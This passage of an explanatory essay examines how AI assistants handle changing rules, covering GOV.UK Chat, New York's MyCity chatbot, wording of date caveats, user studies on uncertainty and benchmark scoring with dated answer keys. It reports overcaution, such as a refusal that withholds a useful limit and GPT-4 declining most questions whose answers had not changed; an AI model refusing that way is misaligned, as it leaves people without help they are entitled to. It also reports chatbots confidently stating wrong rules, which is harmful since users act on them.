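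The system uses Anthropic's Claude models but tells them to ignore their training data and answer only from GOV.UK. DSIT's record and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe how it works:

1. Each time someone publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the chatbot's search index.
2. A filter uses information about each page, such as its document type, to favour authoritative and up-to-date content and remove pages likely to contain personal data. In October 2025 about 100,000 of the site's 700,000 pages remained. The launch announcement counts 80,000 pages of guidance.
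3. A program splits the pages at their headings into shorter passages.
4. A model sorts each message by what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. It can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.
5. A search finds passages close in meaning to the question. A set of weights then moves more current and relevant material up the list.
6. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and another check screens it. The user sees the answer with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

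GDS worked out the weights after reviewing every type of document on the site, so they probably favour guidance over, for example, old press releases. Prior and colleagues used a date filter for German statutes that selected the version in force on the date at issue, whereas GOV.UK Chat looks for current content. That suits most of its users, but someone disputing a benefit decision from two years ago could get today's rule.

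When GOV.UK has only part of an answer, its chatbot gives that part and directs the user to the closest guidance. It does not give advice. The Government Digital Service would rather the chatbot acknowledge a gap or not answer than mislead people. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Government Digital Service says "inaccurate" answers often address only part of a question. This strict definition is sensible for rules, because a missing exception can reverse the result. If the 90% applies to the questions the chatbot answers, then about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate one and 12% none.

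GDS credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models for the improvement, so the figures can't show how much the filtering and ranking contributed. GDS also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but doesn't give those assistants' scores.

### Right sources, wrong answers

In May 2026, LITRG tested the chatbot on common tax questions, including whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income requires registration only above £10,000 and that other factors could still make a return necessary. It also described how else HMRC, the tax authority, might collect the tax. LITRG found the answer comprehensive and useful.

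Another question was whether a person who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. The chatbot said no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the person may well owe tax. This error is among the most serious under the tests of stakes and reversibility, because the person could transfer the house before learning about the tax.

LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 a year had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps pensioners with heating costs. Pensioners have to repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but wrong if they also receive, for instance, £3,000 in rent. Further down, the answer suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked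 to the correct guidance.

The assistant gave both the condition and the referral, but only after telling the reader in the first line that there was nothing to check. An assessor who compares the whole answer with the guidance might pass it, but a pensioner who stops after the first sentence could get an unexpected bill. The first line could have been "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000", which is correct and just as short.

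LITRG's results suggested accuracy below 90% for tax, but LITRG used far fewer questions than GDS and gave no percentage. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot does not draw on HMRC's manuals, which are more detailed than the general guidance. LITRG doesn't report which pages the chatbot used for the question about the house, so the chatbot may have found the wrong passage or misread the right one. Either way, a more current index would not have helped. An assistant can have the latest official text and still leave out a condition, apply the rule to the wrong facts, or answer when it should have asked the user to clarify the question.

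LITRG reminds readers that taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right, and advises them to take screenshots of the answers. A screenshot helped Moffatt recover hundreds of dollars from an airline, but a screenshot of a tax answer may help less in a dispute with a government.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about local rules, drawing on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup reported that it was telling them to break the law, saying that employers could take workers' tips, landlords could lock out tenants, and restaurants could refuse cash. Ten of The Markup's staff asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants pay rent. The chatbot had once answered a reporter correctly, but it told all ten that landlords did not have to. City law forbids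 turning tenants away for using vouchers, with a minor exception for small buildings.

New York City's chatbot page advised users to verify answers through the links that came with them, but the chatbot often gave no links. After the report, the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot still told a reporter it could be used for "professional business advice".

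The problems remained at the end of 2025. When auditors first asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also failed to tell a user who the mayor was. In its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, disputed the technology office's claim of over 95% accuracy. The auditors counted all the questions people asked in August 2025 and put the figure at 84.8% to 92.7%.

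The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 (71%) rated it negatively. The technology office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all questions, which gives a little over 2% but counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, since annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and neither figure measures whether the answers were right.

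In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced plans to scrap it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). After more than two years of chatbot answers, the page now only referred visitors to NYC.gov.

### Which errors came from a change in the rule?

Most of these mistakes are not known to involve a rule that had changed. One way to find out if a rule had changed is to check whether the answer was ever right and, if so, when.

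| Wrong statement | Was it ever right? | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| OPM's form: two years over the limit end a pension | Yes, until 1982 | Caused by change |
| MyCity: restaurants can refuse cash | Probably, until the 2020 law | Possibly caused by change |
| MyCity: employers can take workers' tips | No sign that it was | Plain error |
| GOV.UK Chat: no tax on a house given to a sister | No sign that it was | Plain error |
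| Air Canada: travellers can claim the fare after flying | The tribunal's decision doesn't say | Unknown |

Even the cause of the cash answer is uncertain. The law was three years old when the chatbot launched, so the model may have learned what was true before the law passed, or it may have answered without finding a relevant page.

Newer sources can correct the advice on Richmond's pension but not the answer about the house. Sending the person to the official page can catch both kinds of error, if they read the page and it is right.

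### When the official page is out of date

Richmond consulted an official form that was about four years behind the law. The board that first heard his appeal said he would presumably have learned of the change if he had asked OPM instead of the Navy. That seems doubtful, because OPM had published the outdated form.

Some institutions label their old pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, which sets out the general rule that officials' mistakes do not bind the federal government, carries a notice that it is archived and may be outdated. But OPM's form was accurate when written and gave Richmond no reason to suspect that it had expired. An assistant that refers someone to an outdated page with no such notice passes on the error with official backing, so it should run the same checks on pages it refers people to as on pages it answers from.

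If the official page doesn't seem to reflect the current law, the assistant should give the person both versions of the rule and direct them to the office that will decide their case, preferably to get a written answer. The answer may not bind a government, but it comes from the people who will apply the rule.

Until the official source replies, it is usually safer to follow the stricter version of the rule. In the summer of 2025, Gatwick was reportedly accepting 2-litre containers before it publicised the change, and a passenger who trusted the old notice lost nothing by packing small bottles. Richmond's outdated form, by contrast, allowed more than the law did. An assistant that had found both the form and the 1982 amendment could have told him to stay under the limit that year.

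## What should an answer say about how current it is?

The form that cost Charles Richmond six months of his pension was correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. If the form had shown that year next to the earnings limit, Richmond might have asked whether the limit still applied in 1986. An assistant can help people ask that question by telling them how old its information is and why the rule may have changed.

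### Two kinds of doubt

A remembered rule can be wrong because the model misremembers it, or because the rule has changed since the model learned it. The survival formula multiplies the two chances together, so very different rules can end up with the same score. Here are two rules 18 months after the training cutoff:

| Rule | Chance the model learned it correctly | Chance it still stands | Chance the answer is right |
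|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, lasts 3 years on average | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Obscure, lasts 30 years on average | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

If a model reported only "55% confident" for both the well-known rule and the obscure one, the people asking wouldn't know that they need to check them differently. Someone checking the well-known rule needs a recent source, because a page from two years ago will just repeat what the model learned. For the obscure rule, almost any reliable copy will do, even an old one.

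The wording should therefore differ too. "The limit was 100ml in December 2024, but it may have changed since" expresses doubt about whether the rule still stands, while "I think the limit is 100ml, but I may be misremembering" expresses doubt about the model's memory. Mixing them up misleads people. If GOV.UK Chat had added "this may be out of date" to its answer about giving a house to a sister, it would have implied that such gifts used to be free of tax, and there is no sign that they were. A traveller who is told "I'm not sure it's 100ml" might find a 2023 page that gives 100ml and stop looking, though the limit may have changed since.

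### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024 and it can't search. A traveller flying from Edinburgh the next day asks whether a 200ml bottle of shampoo can go in a cabin bag. The 100ml limit was still in place in June 2025 but was gone by August.

| Answer | Wording | Asked in June 2025 | Asked in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "No. Liquids in cabin bags have to be in containers of 100ml or less." | Right | Wrong, with no hint of it |
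| General disclaimer | The same, plus "My information may be out of date, so please check before you travel." | Right | Wrong, with a vague hint |
| Specific and dated | "Probably not. The limit at Edinburgh was 100ml per container in December 2024, the latest I know of. UK airports have been installing scanners that allow larger containers, so it may have changed. The airport's security page will have the current limit. If you can't check, pack a 100ml bottle." | Right | First two words wrong, the rest still true |
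| Refusal | "I can't advise on current security rules. Please contact your airport." | No help | No help |

The general disclaimer applies to almost anything the model could say about the world, so the traveller can't use it to judge whether this rule is a risky one. They also have to work out what to check and where. The specific answer includes the rule and the date, so the traveller can judge how old the information is. The reason helps them know what to look for, and the last sentence helps if they have no time to look. The answer's statement about December 2024 will still be true after the limit ends.

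The refusal never states anything false, but it withholds the 100ml figure and the news about scanners, both of which the traveller could use.

The specific answer is the longest, at 50 words compared with 14 for the bare one. An assistant can shorten it without losing much: "Probably not. The limit at Edinburgh was 100ml in December 2024, but new scanners may have ended it, so check the airport's security page."

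A bigger problem is that the date may be falsely precise. A model has no record of when it learned a rule, and airport notices may become sparse in its training data well before its stated cutoff. "In December 2024" would then be more precise than the training data supports. If the model can cite a dated source, such as a notice from June 2024, it should give that date. Otherwise "the latest I know of, from around 2024" is safer. The model also shouldn't invent a reason why the rule may have changed. Without one, it can say how often such rules tend to change, or leave the reason out.

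### When the assistant can search

Once the assistant has found a current official page, the assistant's training cutoff no longer matters to the traveller. In August 2025, a good answer would be: "Yes. Edinburgh Airport announced in July 2025 that it had ended the 100ml limit, so a 200ml bottle is fine. The airport you fly home from may still have the limit." The warning about the return airport is more useful to the traveller than another caveat about Edinburgh would be.

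An assistant should give the date the rule took effect if the page includes it, and otherwise the date on the page. "I checked today" can mislead, because the page may be from 2023. If the page is undated, the assistant can mention that, as in "Gatwick's page lists a 2-litre limit but gives no date." If a search turns up nothing new, the assistant can say "I found no sign of a change," but "the rule hasn't changed" may be wrong.

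### When the trip is months away

Suppose the traveller asks on 1 June 2025 about a flight on 20 October, and the assistant searches and finds that the limit is 100ml. The search removes nearly all the doubt about the model's memory, but it can't rule out a change in the four and a half months before the flight. If such limits last 3 years on average, the chance of a change in that time is about 12%.

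The answer should state the date on which the rule applies and tell the traveller when to check again: "The liquid limit is 100ml today, 1 June. The airport may drop the limit before October, so check its security page again in the week you fly." If the airport has announced a date for the change, the assistant should describe it as planned, because it may be postponed, as the start of the EU's high-risk AI duties was.

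### When the person cites a rule the model doesn't know

A traveller who has read that the 100ml limit has ended at Edinburgh Airport may ask in August 2025 whether the new rule covers shampoo. The assistant should search if it can. Otherwise, it may wrongly tell the traveller that the old limit still applies. This is worse than an ordinary outdated answer because it may convince the traveller that correct information is wrong.

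ChatGPT did this when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has had to guard against the same mistake. Willison compared versions of the company's instructions to Claude and notes that those for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. He explains that the model would deny this without that line, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. A model could easily make a similar mistake about the liquids limit. If its training data covered the missed 2022 target and the return of the limit in June 2024, it could take the news from Edinburgh for another false start.

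Anthropic dropped the line about Trump for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff, but it still tells its models about some events they would otherwise miss. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's training data ends before this, so Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that carries the model's English instructions, includes a notice of the events. Under the notice, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and bear in mind that the situation may have changed since. A developer can add notices like this for a few prominent events, but not for every rule change at every airport and journal.

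Agreeing with everything people say is no better, because their information can also be out of date. Someone who told an assistant on 10 June 2024 that Inverness allowed 2 litres would have been wrong, although that had been true two days earlier.

Anthropic's instructions to Opus 5 handle this with neutrality. Without search, Claude neither confirms nor denies claims about events after its cutoff that it can't verify. That rules out the worst answer, but strict neutrality ignores the fact that the person's claim is itself evidence. Suppose the model thinks there is a 20% chance that a limit has ended. Suppose also that half of the people who ask would mention the end of the limit if it had happened, and 5% would mention it by mistake if it hadn't. These shares are invented. Once someone does mention it, the chance that the limit has ended is

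(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

So the answer can favour the traveller's claim: "You may well be right. The limit was still 100ml in December 2024, the latest I know of, but airports were installing scanners that would let them end it. You can check the current limit on Edinburgh Airport's security page." The answer should favour a claim less if it would save the person money or trouble, since people are more likely to believe such things by mistake.

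### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave and present them as aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its framework a target, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

The constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, opposes defensive caveats. It rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Its section on honesty also says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Askell and colleagues worry that a model required always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A rule to end every answer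 with "check the official website" could plausibly teach the same lesson.

Anthropic gives Claude more concrete instructions in its system prompt, the text Claude receives at the start of each conversation. Under the November 2026 version for Opus 5, which gives the cutoff as the end of May 2026, Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone today. For current events, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats brief.

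These instructions conflict when the question is about a rule. One of them is "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so". Almost any institutional rule could be superseded, so if Claude followed this literally, it would add a warning to almost every answer about one. That is hard to reconcile with the instructions to keep caveats brief and mention the cutoff only when relevant. The prompt also doesn't clearly separate uncertain memory from possibly outdated knowledge. When Claude isn't sure that it remembers something correctly, it is supposed to suggest a search for *newer* information, though an old page would often answer the question. The prompt's example of changeable knowledge is who holds office, and it has no guidance on questions about a future trip or a past dispute.

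The passage on children's medicines comes much closer to what answers about rules need. If someone says a medicine is for a child, Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't, it should give no dose from memory and should direct the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Here Claude refers the person elsewhere without answering, in a case where a small error can do lasting harm and the official source is usually printed on the bottle. Few questions about liquids or parking meet both conditions.

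It is less clear how Anthropic instructs Claude when search is on. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the prompt for current models, the one it uses in some chats with search turned off. An earlier edition of the page, *System Prompts*, includes an April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 that covers tools. It encourages Claude to look things up itself instead of asking the person to, and to search again when the results are off target. This is sensible for questions about rules, provided that Claude also reports what it found and how old that information was.

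OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ties caveats more closely to what the user does. It lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors, and its rule of thumb is that the model should do so whenever this would, or should, change the user's behavior. It also lists outdated information separately from gaps in the model's knowledge, a distinction that Anthropic's prompt blurs. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An answer that gives the date of its information doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. For example, "The limit was 100ml in December 2024" is still true in August 2025, even though the limit has gone.

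OpenAI has revised the document twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and a February update made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first. Both changes would improve answers about rules if the model drops needless caveats but keeps the one the answer depends on.

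### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Experiments suggest that people act on expressions of uncertainty, and that small differences in wording may matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

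This mildly favors "the latest I know of" over "rules are subject to change". The evidence is limited because a significant result for one phrase and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the phrases differ, and because the uncertainty was about medical facts, where the first kind of doubt dominates.

People also tend to trust answers too much when they contain no such signal. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to match each model's confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better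 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The finding on length favours the bare answer about Edinburgh over the 50-word one, because the details about scanners could make the longer answer sound more authoritative. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also has a limit, because models can be very confident in outdated answers. The wording would have to depend on an estimate of whether the rule has changed.

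More hedging isn't always better. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with an AI helper that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the helper most, were most satisfied and played best when it expressed medium uncertainty. A word game is very different from a visa question, and the right amount of hedging surely depends on how often the helper is wrong.

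Admitting specific uncertainty seems to reduce trust very little. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, in which they reported facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. Like a numerical range, a date gives readers something definite to judge.

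People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, at least in computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings about app permissions less and less. Both declines were much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A statement about scanners at Edinburgh and one about a journal's new editor would differ in both appearance and content, so they may hold attention better than a fixed disclaimer. Nobody seems to have tested this with assistants.

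There is even less evidence on where to put a caveat. The phrases that worked in Kim and colleagues' experiment came at the start, but the experiment didn't compare positions. GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel answer is still the best argument for using the first sentence to state a condition that can reverse the answer. A link or the date of a page can go at the end.

### Should every answer carry a warning?

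If an assistant attaches the same warning to every answer, the warning can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers about rules are outdated, and that a person is willing to check 30. If all 100 have a warning, the person can only pick 30 at random and will catch 6 outdated answers on average. If the assistant warns on only 30 answers, and 15 of those are outdated, the person can check those 30 and catch all 15.

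The first argument for warning every time is that the other 5 stale answers now come without a warning, and people who have learned that the assistant flags doubtful answers will take the lack of a warning as reassurance. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people already trust assistants too much. An assistant that warns only when its confidence is low would also miss many stale answers. Developers worried about liability have another reason to warn every time, though a blanket disclaimer did not correct what New York's chatbot told landlords.

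Putting warnings on selected answers is better than putting them on every answer, if the assistant selects well. Random selection is worse than warning on everything. If 20 of 100 answers are stale and the assistant puts warnings on 30 at random, it will flag only about 6 of the stale ones, and the other 14 will look safe. The assistant should decide when to warn based on the kind of rule, how old its information is and what the person could lose if the answer is out of date.

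Dates are short enough to include in every answer, but they are more informative when the assistant has searched, because they then differ from page to page. Answers from a model's memory all have the same cutoff, so "as of May 2026" soon becomes another fixed disclaimer.

OpenAI's rule of thumb, which is to mention uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, is a good test for the remaining cases. A traveller who asks about a 200ml bottle needs to know that the limit may have gone up, because it could change what they pack. The answer can leave this out if they ask whether 100ml bottles are allowed at Edinburgh, because the old and new limits both allow them.

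## How can answers be scored when the right answer depends on the date?

Most tests of language models compare each answer with a fixed answer key. A key that gives the liquids limit at Heathrow as 100ml is right for a flight in June 2025 but wrong for one in June 2026, so a test that still used it then would mark up-to-date answers as wrong. A test about rules that change needs *dated ground truth*, a record that lists each correct answer with its source and the period when it is valid.

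### A record for Heathrow

| Field | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can I take a 200ml bottle of shampoo through security in my hand luggage? | Same |
| Place | Heathrow, all terminals | Same |
| Answer | No. Containers can hold at most 100ml, even if they are part full | Yes. Containers can hold up to 2 litres |
| In force from | November 2006 | 23 January 2026 at the latest |
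| In force until | 22 January 2026 at the latest | No end known |
| Official source | Heathrow's security page at the time | Heathrow's announcement of 23 January 2026 |
| Archived copy | A capture of that page from before the change | The copy of the announcement on a trade website |

The question has to mention shampoo because a 200ml bottle of prescribed medicine was allowed all along. The words "part full" come from the government's *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports*, which matter to anyone with 50ml left in a big bottle. The place has to be as specific as the rule, so if two terminals had different limits, each would need its own record.

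The new version's start date is uncertain. The National's *Heathrow lifts 100ml liquid limit and lets passengers keep laptops in bags* (2026) reported the 2-litre limit on 23 January, the day Heathrow announced that its scanners were in place in every terminal. Some terminals may have adopted the new limit earlier, so a careful test would leave out questions about the weeks just before that date.

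The same answer can be right in two separate periods. London City Airport raised its liquids limit to 2 litres after installing scanners in 2023, according to Shortlist's *Heathrow Airport now lets you take your big shampoo*, and went back to 100ml in June 2024. A record for London City therefore needs three rows, one for each period, with 100ml as the answer in the first and third.

Official sources can also contradict each other. The Civil Aviation Authority's undated page, *Items that are allowed in baggage*, gives 100ml as the limit under current regulations, while the government's guidance says some airports allow 2 litres. Whoever builds the record has to use the source that decides the limit, here the airport, and should note the conflict so that nobody later changes the entry to match the Civil Aviation Authority's page.

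An archived copy lets someone check the record after the live page has changed. The UK Government Web Archive has a copy of *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports* from 14 August 2026, but the guidance tells passengers to check with their airport and doesn't name any airports, so it can't prove the Heathrow answer.

Questions about future dates also need a field for the day the change became public. Nobody asking in June 2025 about a flight in June 2026 could have learned that the 100ml limit would be gone by then, so a fair test would accept "100ml today, but check again before you fly".

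### Where the histories come from

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned legislation sites, such as buzer.de for German federal law | The text of each version, with dates | Rules made by venues and companies, and how officials apply the law |
| Amendment logs, such as the list of updates on many government pages | The day on which a page changed | Often the old wording, and whether the rule changed or only a typo |
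| Web archives | A venue's page as it looked on certain days | Everything between two captures, and pages that block archiving |

Most venue rules leave only the last kind of trace. If one capture from 1 June shows 100ml and the next, from 1 September, shows 2 litres, the limit changed sometime in between, and the test has to leave out questions about those three months. For a rule that changes every three years, this removes only about one month in twelve. But an archive with a capture every three months would probably have missed the eight-day 2-litre limit at Inverness.

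Sometimes a venue leaves no dated record of a change, as with Gatwick. Shortlist dates the change there to late 2025, months after passengers first reported it. The best available date is therefore "some time between July and the end of 2025", and a test should leave out questions about Gatwick for those months.

Announcements give planned dates, which are tempting to use because they are exact but can turn out to be wrong. The EU's high-risk AI duties, for example, did not begin on the date planned for them.

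### Marking an answer

A grader first works out which version of the rule an answer states and whether it warns that the rule may have changed. The grader can then use the record to score the answer. The examples below answer the shampoo question for a flight from Heathrow in June 2026.

| Mark | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | States the version in force on the date at issue | "Yes, up to 2 litres." |
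| Needlessly hedged | States that version with a warning it doesn't need | "Yes, Heathrow's page allows 2 litres today, but my information may be out of date." |
| Stale and flagged | States an earlier version and warns that it may have changed | "The limit was 100ml in December 2024, but new scanners may have ended it." |
| Stale and unflagged | States an earlier version as if it still applied | "No, the limit is 100ml." |
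| Never true | States something that was never the rule there | "No, the limit is 50ml." |

The bare answer "No, the limit is 100ml" is scored "current" for a flight on 1 June 2025 but "stale and unflagged" for one on 1 June 2026. The answer that mentions new scanners would be scored "current" for the 2025 flight and "stale but flagged" for the 2026 one.

Answers that give another place's rule are scored as "never true". For example, an assistant that tells a passenger at Jersey Airport that 2 litres is fine has stated a rule that exists elsewhere but has never applied in Jersey. For questions about past disputes, scorers also need a label for answers that apply a rule from the wrong date. They need to count refusals separately.

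The hardest mark to give fairly is "needlessly hedged". A marker who knows that a rule didn't change will tend to call any warning about it needless, but the assistant didn't know that. The test's designers should decide beforehand when a warning is reasonable. One option is to allow a warning once the survival formula gives at least a 10% chance that the rule has changed since the date of the assistant's information. That takes about four months for rules that last 3 years on average, and a little over three years for rules that last 30.

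The test also needs a definition of a flag. If "please check before you travel" is enough, a developer could add that sentence to every answer, and every stale answer would count as flagged. It seems better to require a date or a reason why this particular rule may have changed.

### Why a test needs rules that stayed the same

If every rule in a test has changed, an assistant can do well by doubting everything it remembers. In Zhang and Choi's experiment, GPT-4 declined most questions whose answers had changed, but also most whose answers had not, which a test with only changed answers would have missed. The German statute study draws all its questions from amended sections, so it can detect outdated answers but not needless warnings.

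The unchanged rules should also resemble the changed ones. A test that mixed airport liquid limits that had changed with voting ages that hadn't would mostly measure whether a model can distinguish the two topics. Heathrow and Jersey make a better pair because the question and the original rule are the same for both airports, but Innes found Jersey still restricting passengers to small containers in August 2026. A model that generalizes the news to "the 100ml rule is over" will get Heathrow right and Jersey wrong.

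### Scoring stated confidence

The marks treat a warning as present or absent. If an assistant also gives the chance that its answer is right on the date at issue, the *Brier score* can measure how good that estimate is. For each answer it takes

(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score for the test is the average, and lower is better.

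Suppose 40% of the rules in a test have changed, and a model always gives the answer it remembers. It gets all the changed rules wrong and the others right.

| Confidence the model states | Changed rules | Unchanged rules | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 on everything | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 on everything | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 on changed rules, 0.9 on unchanged ones | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

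All four models give identical answers. The third would tie for the best score on a test made up only of changed rules, but it has the worst score here.

The last row assumes that the model detects every change, which no model can do from memory. Suppose instead that it gives a confidence of 0.2 for 70% of the changed rules and 20% of the unchanged ones, and 0.9 for the rest. Its score is then 0.19, only a little better than giving 0.55 every time. Much of the penalty comes from the changes it misses, because a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81.

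A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or by false modesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the score it can expect is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when c equals p. The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and it shrinks as the model gets better at separating safe answers from doubtful ones. This property also makes the score a candidate reward for training.

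Calibration error, the measure that Zhang and Choi used, does not capture whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that stated 0.6 for every answer in the example would be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers are right, but a traveller could not tell which ones to check. Its Brier score would be 0.24, much worse than the 0.02 in the last row.

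The share of changed rules greatly affects the result. If only 10% had changed, a constant confidence of 0.9 would score 0.09 instead of 0.33. Test designers should therefore report separate scores for changed and unchanged rules, so that readers can weight them to match the questions they care about. They should also require a best guess and a confidence level even when the assistant would otherwise decline, because a model could improve its score by skipping hard questions.

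### CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia and colleagues published in February 2026, is probably the closest thing to a large test of institutional rules. It has 22,066 questions with reference answers, drawn from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The team had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions about each page from the point of view of invented people of various ages, incomes and regions. They based the style on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, to avoid the stiff wording that models tend to produce. Three people then reviewed the same sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice.

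The scoring works fact by fact:

1. A small classifier removes answers that decline the question.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the reference answer into K separate facts and the tested model's answer into separate claims.
3. The same Llama model decides whether the reference facts support each claim.
4. Precision is the share of claims with support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1.
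5. The final score, F1@K, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference contains 10 facts, and an answer makes 16 claims, 8 of them supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and the score is about 0.62.

Without example answers to imitate, the eleven models averaged between 0.75 (Kimi-K2) and 0.87 (Claude 4.5 Haiku). Showing them three examples first made little difference. Five models improved slightly, six got slightly worse, and the highest abstention rate rose from just under 1.4% to 1.58%. These results cover 7,355 of the questions, or 500 for the ChatGPT models. The typical answer scored higher than these averages. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of its answers scored very badly. Majithia and colleagues see this unpredictability as a serious obstacle to trust, as it surely is for someone claiming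 a benefit.

F1@K works less well for rules than for general information. An answer that gets nine of ten facts right and adds one wrong claim scores 0.9, even if the wrong claim is the income limit that determines whether the person has to repay money. Outdated answers will often have this kind of error, since an amendment may change only one number on a page.

The scoring also seems to discourage the caution needed in answers about rules. Reference answers that rarely defer to other authorities make sense for measuring what a model knows. But an answer might contain all ten reference facts and add that the rate may have changed and that the council can confirm it. That warning is useful but can't raise the score, and if the judge counts it as two unsupported claims, the score drops from 1 to 0.91.

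However, the judge seems to have been lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the references contained, and still had the highest average. If a reference had 10 facts, an answer with 27 claims could reach 0.87 only if the judge found support for about 21 of them. Some of those 21 could be restatements, but others probably weren't in the reference. The judge was also one of the eleven models tested, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

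The reference answers are not all sound either. In one row that the paper prints, someone under 18 asks how to get help from HMRC to fund an employee's tax refund. The reference answer gives the normal wait as three weeks, then adds that it can take "up to 10 days".

Majithia and colleagues warn that changes to GOV.UK will make the set out of date almost immediately after release. Each row includes a link to its source and the date the model wrote it, but not the period for which the answer is valid. When a benefit rate goes up in April, the row doesn't show that its answer has expired, and an assistant that gives the new rate will lose marks. The team is working on a program to issue regular updates. Adding start and end dates to each row would help more, because old answers could then stay in the set to test questions about past years.

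### What happens when the key gets old

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many answer keys were out of date in five widely used tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. One key still gave China as the most populous country, though India has overtaken it. The team picked out the questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers with a search program, and compared them with the keys. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys to these questions were out of date.

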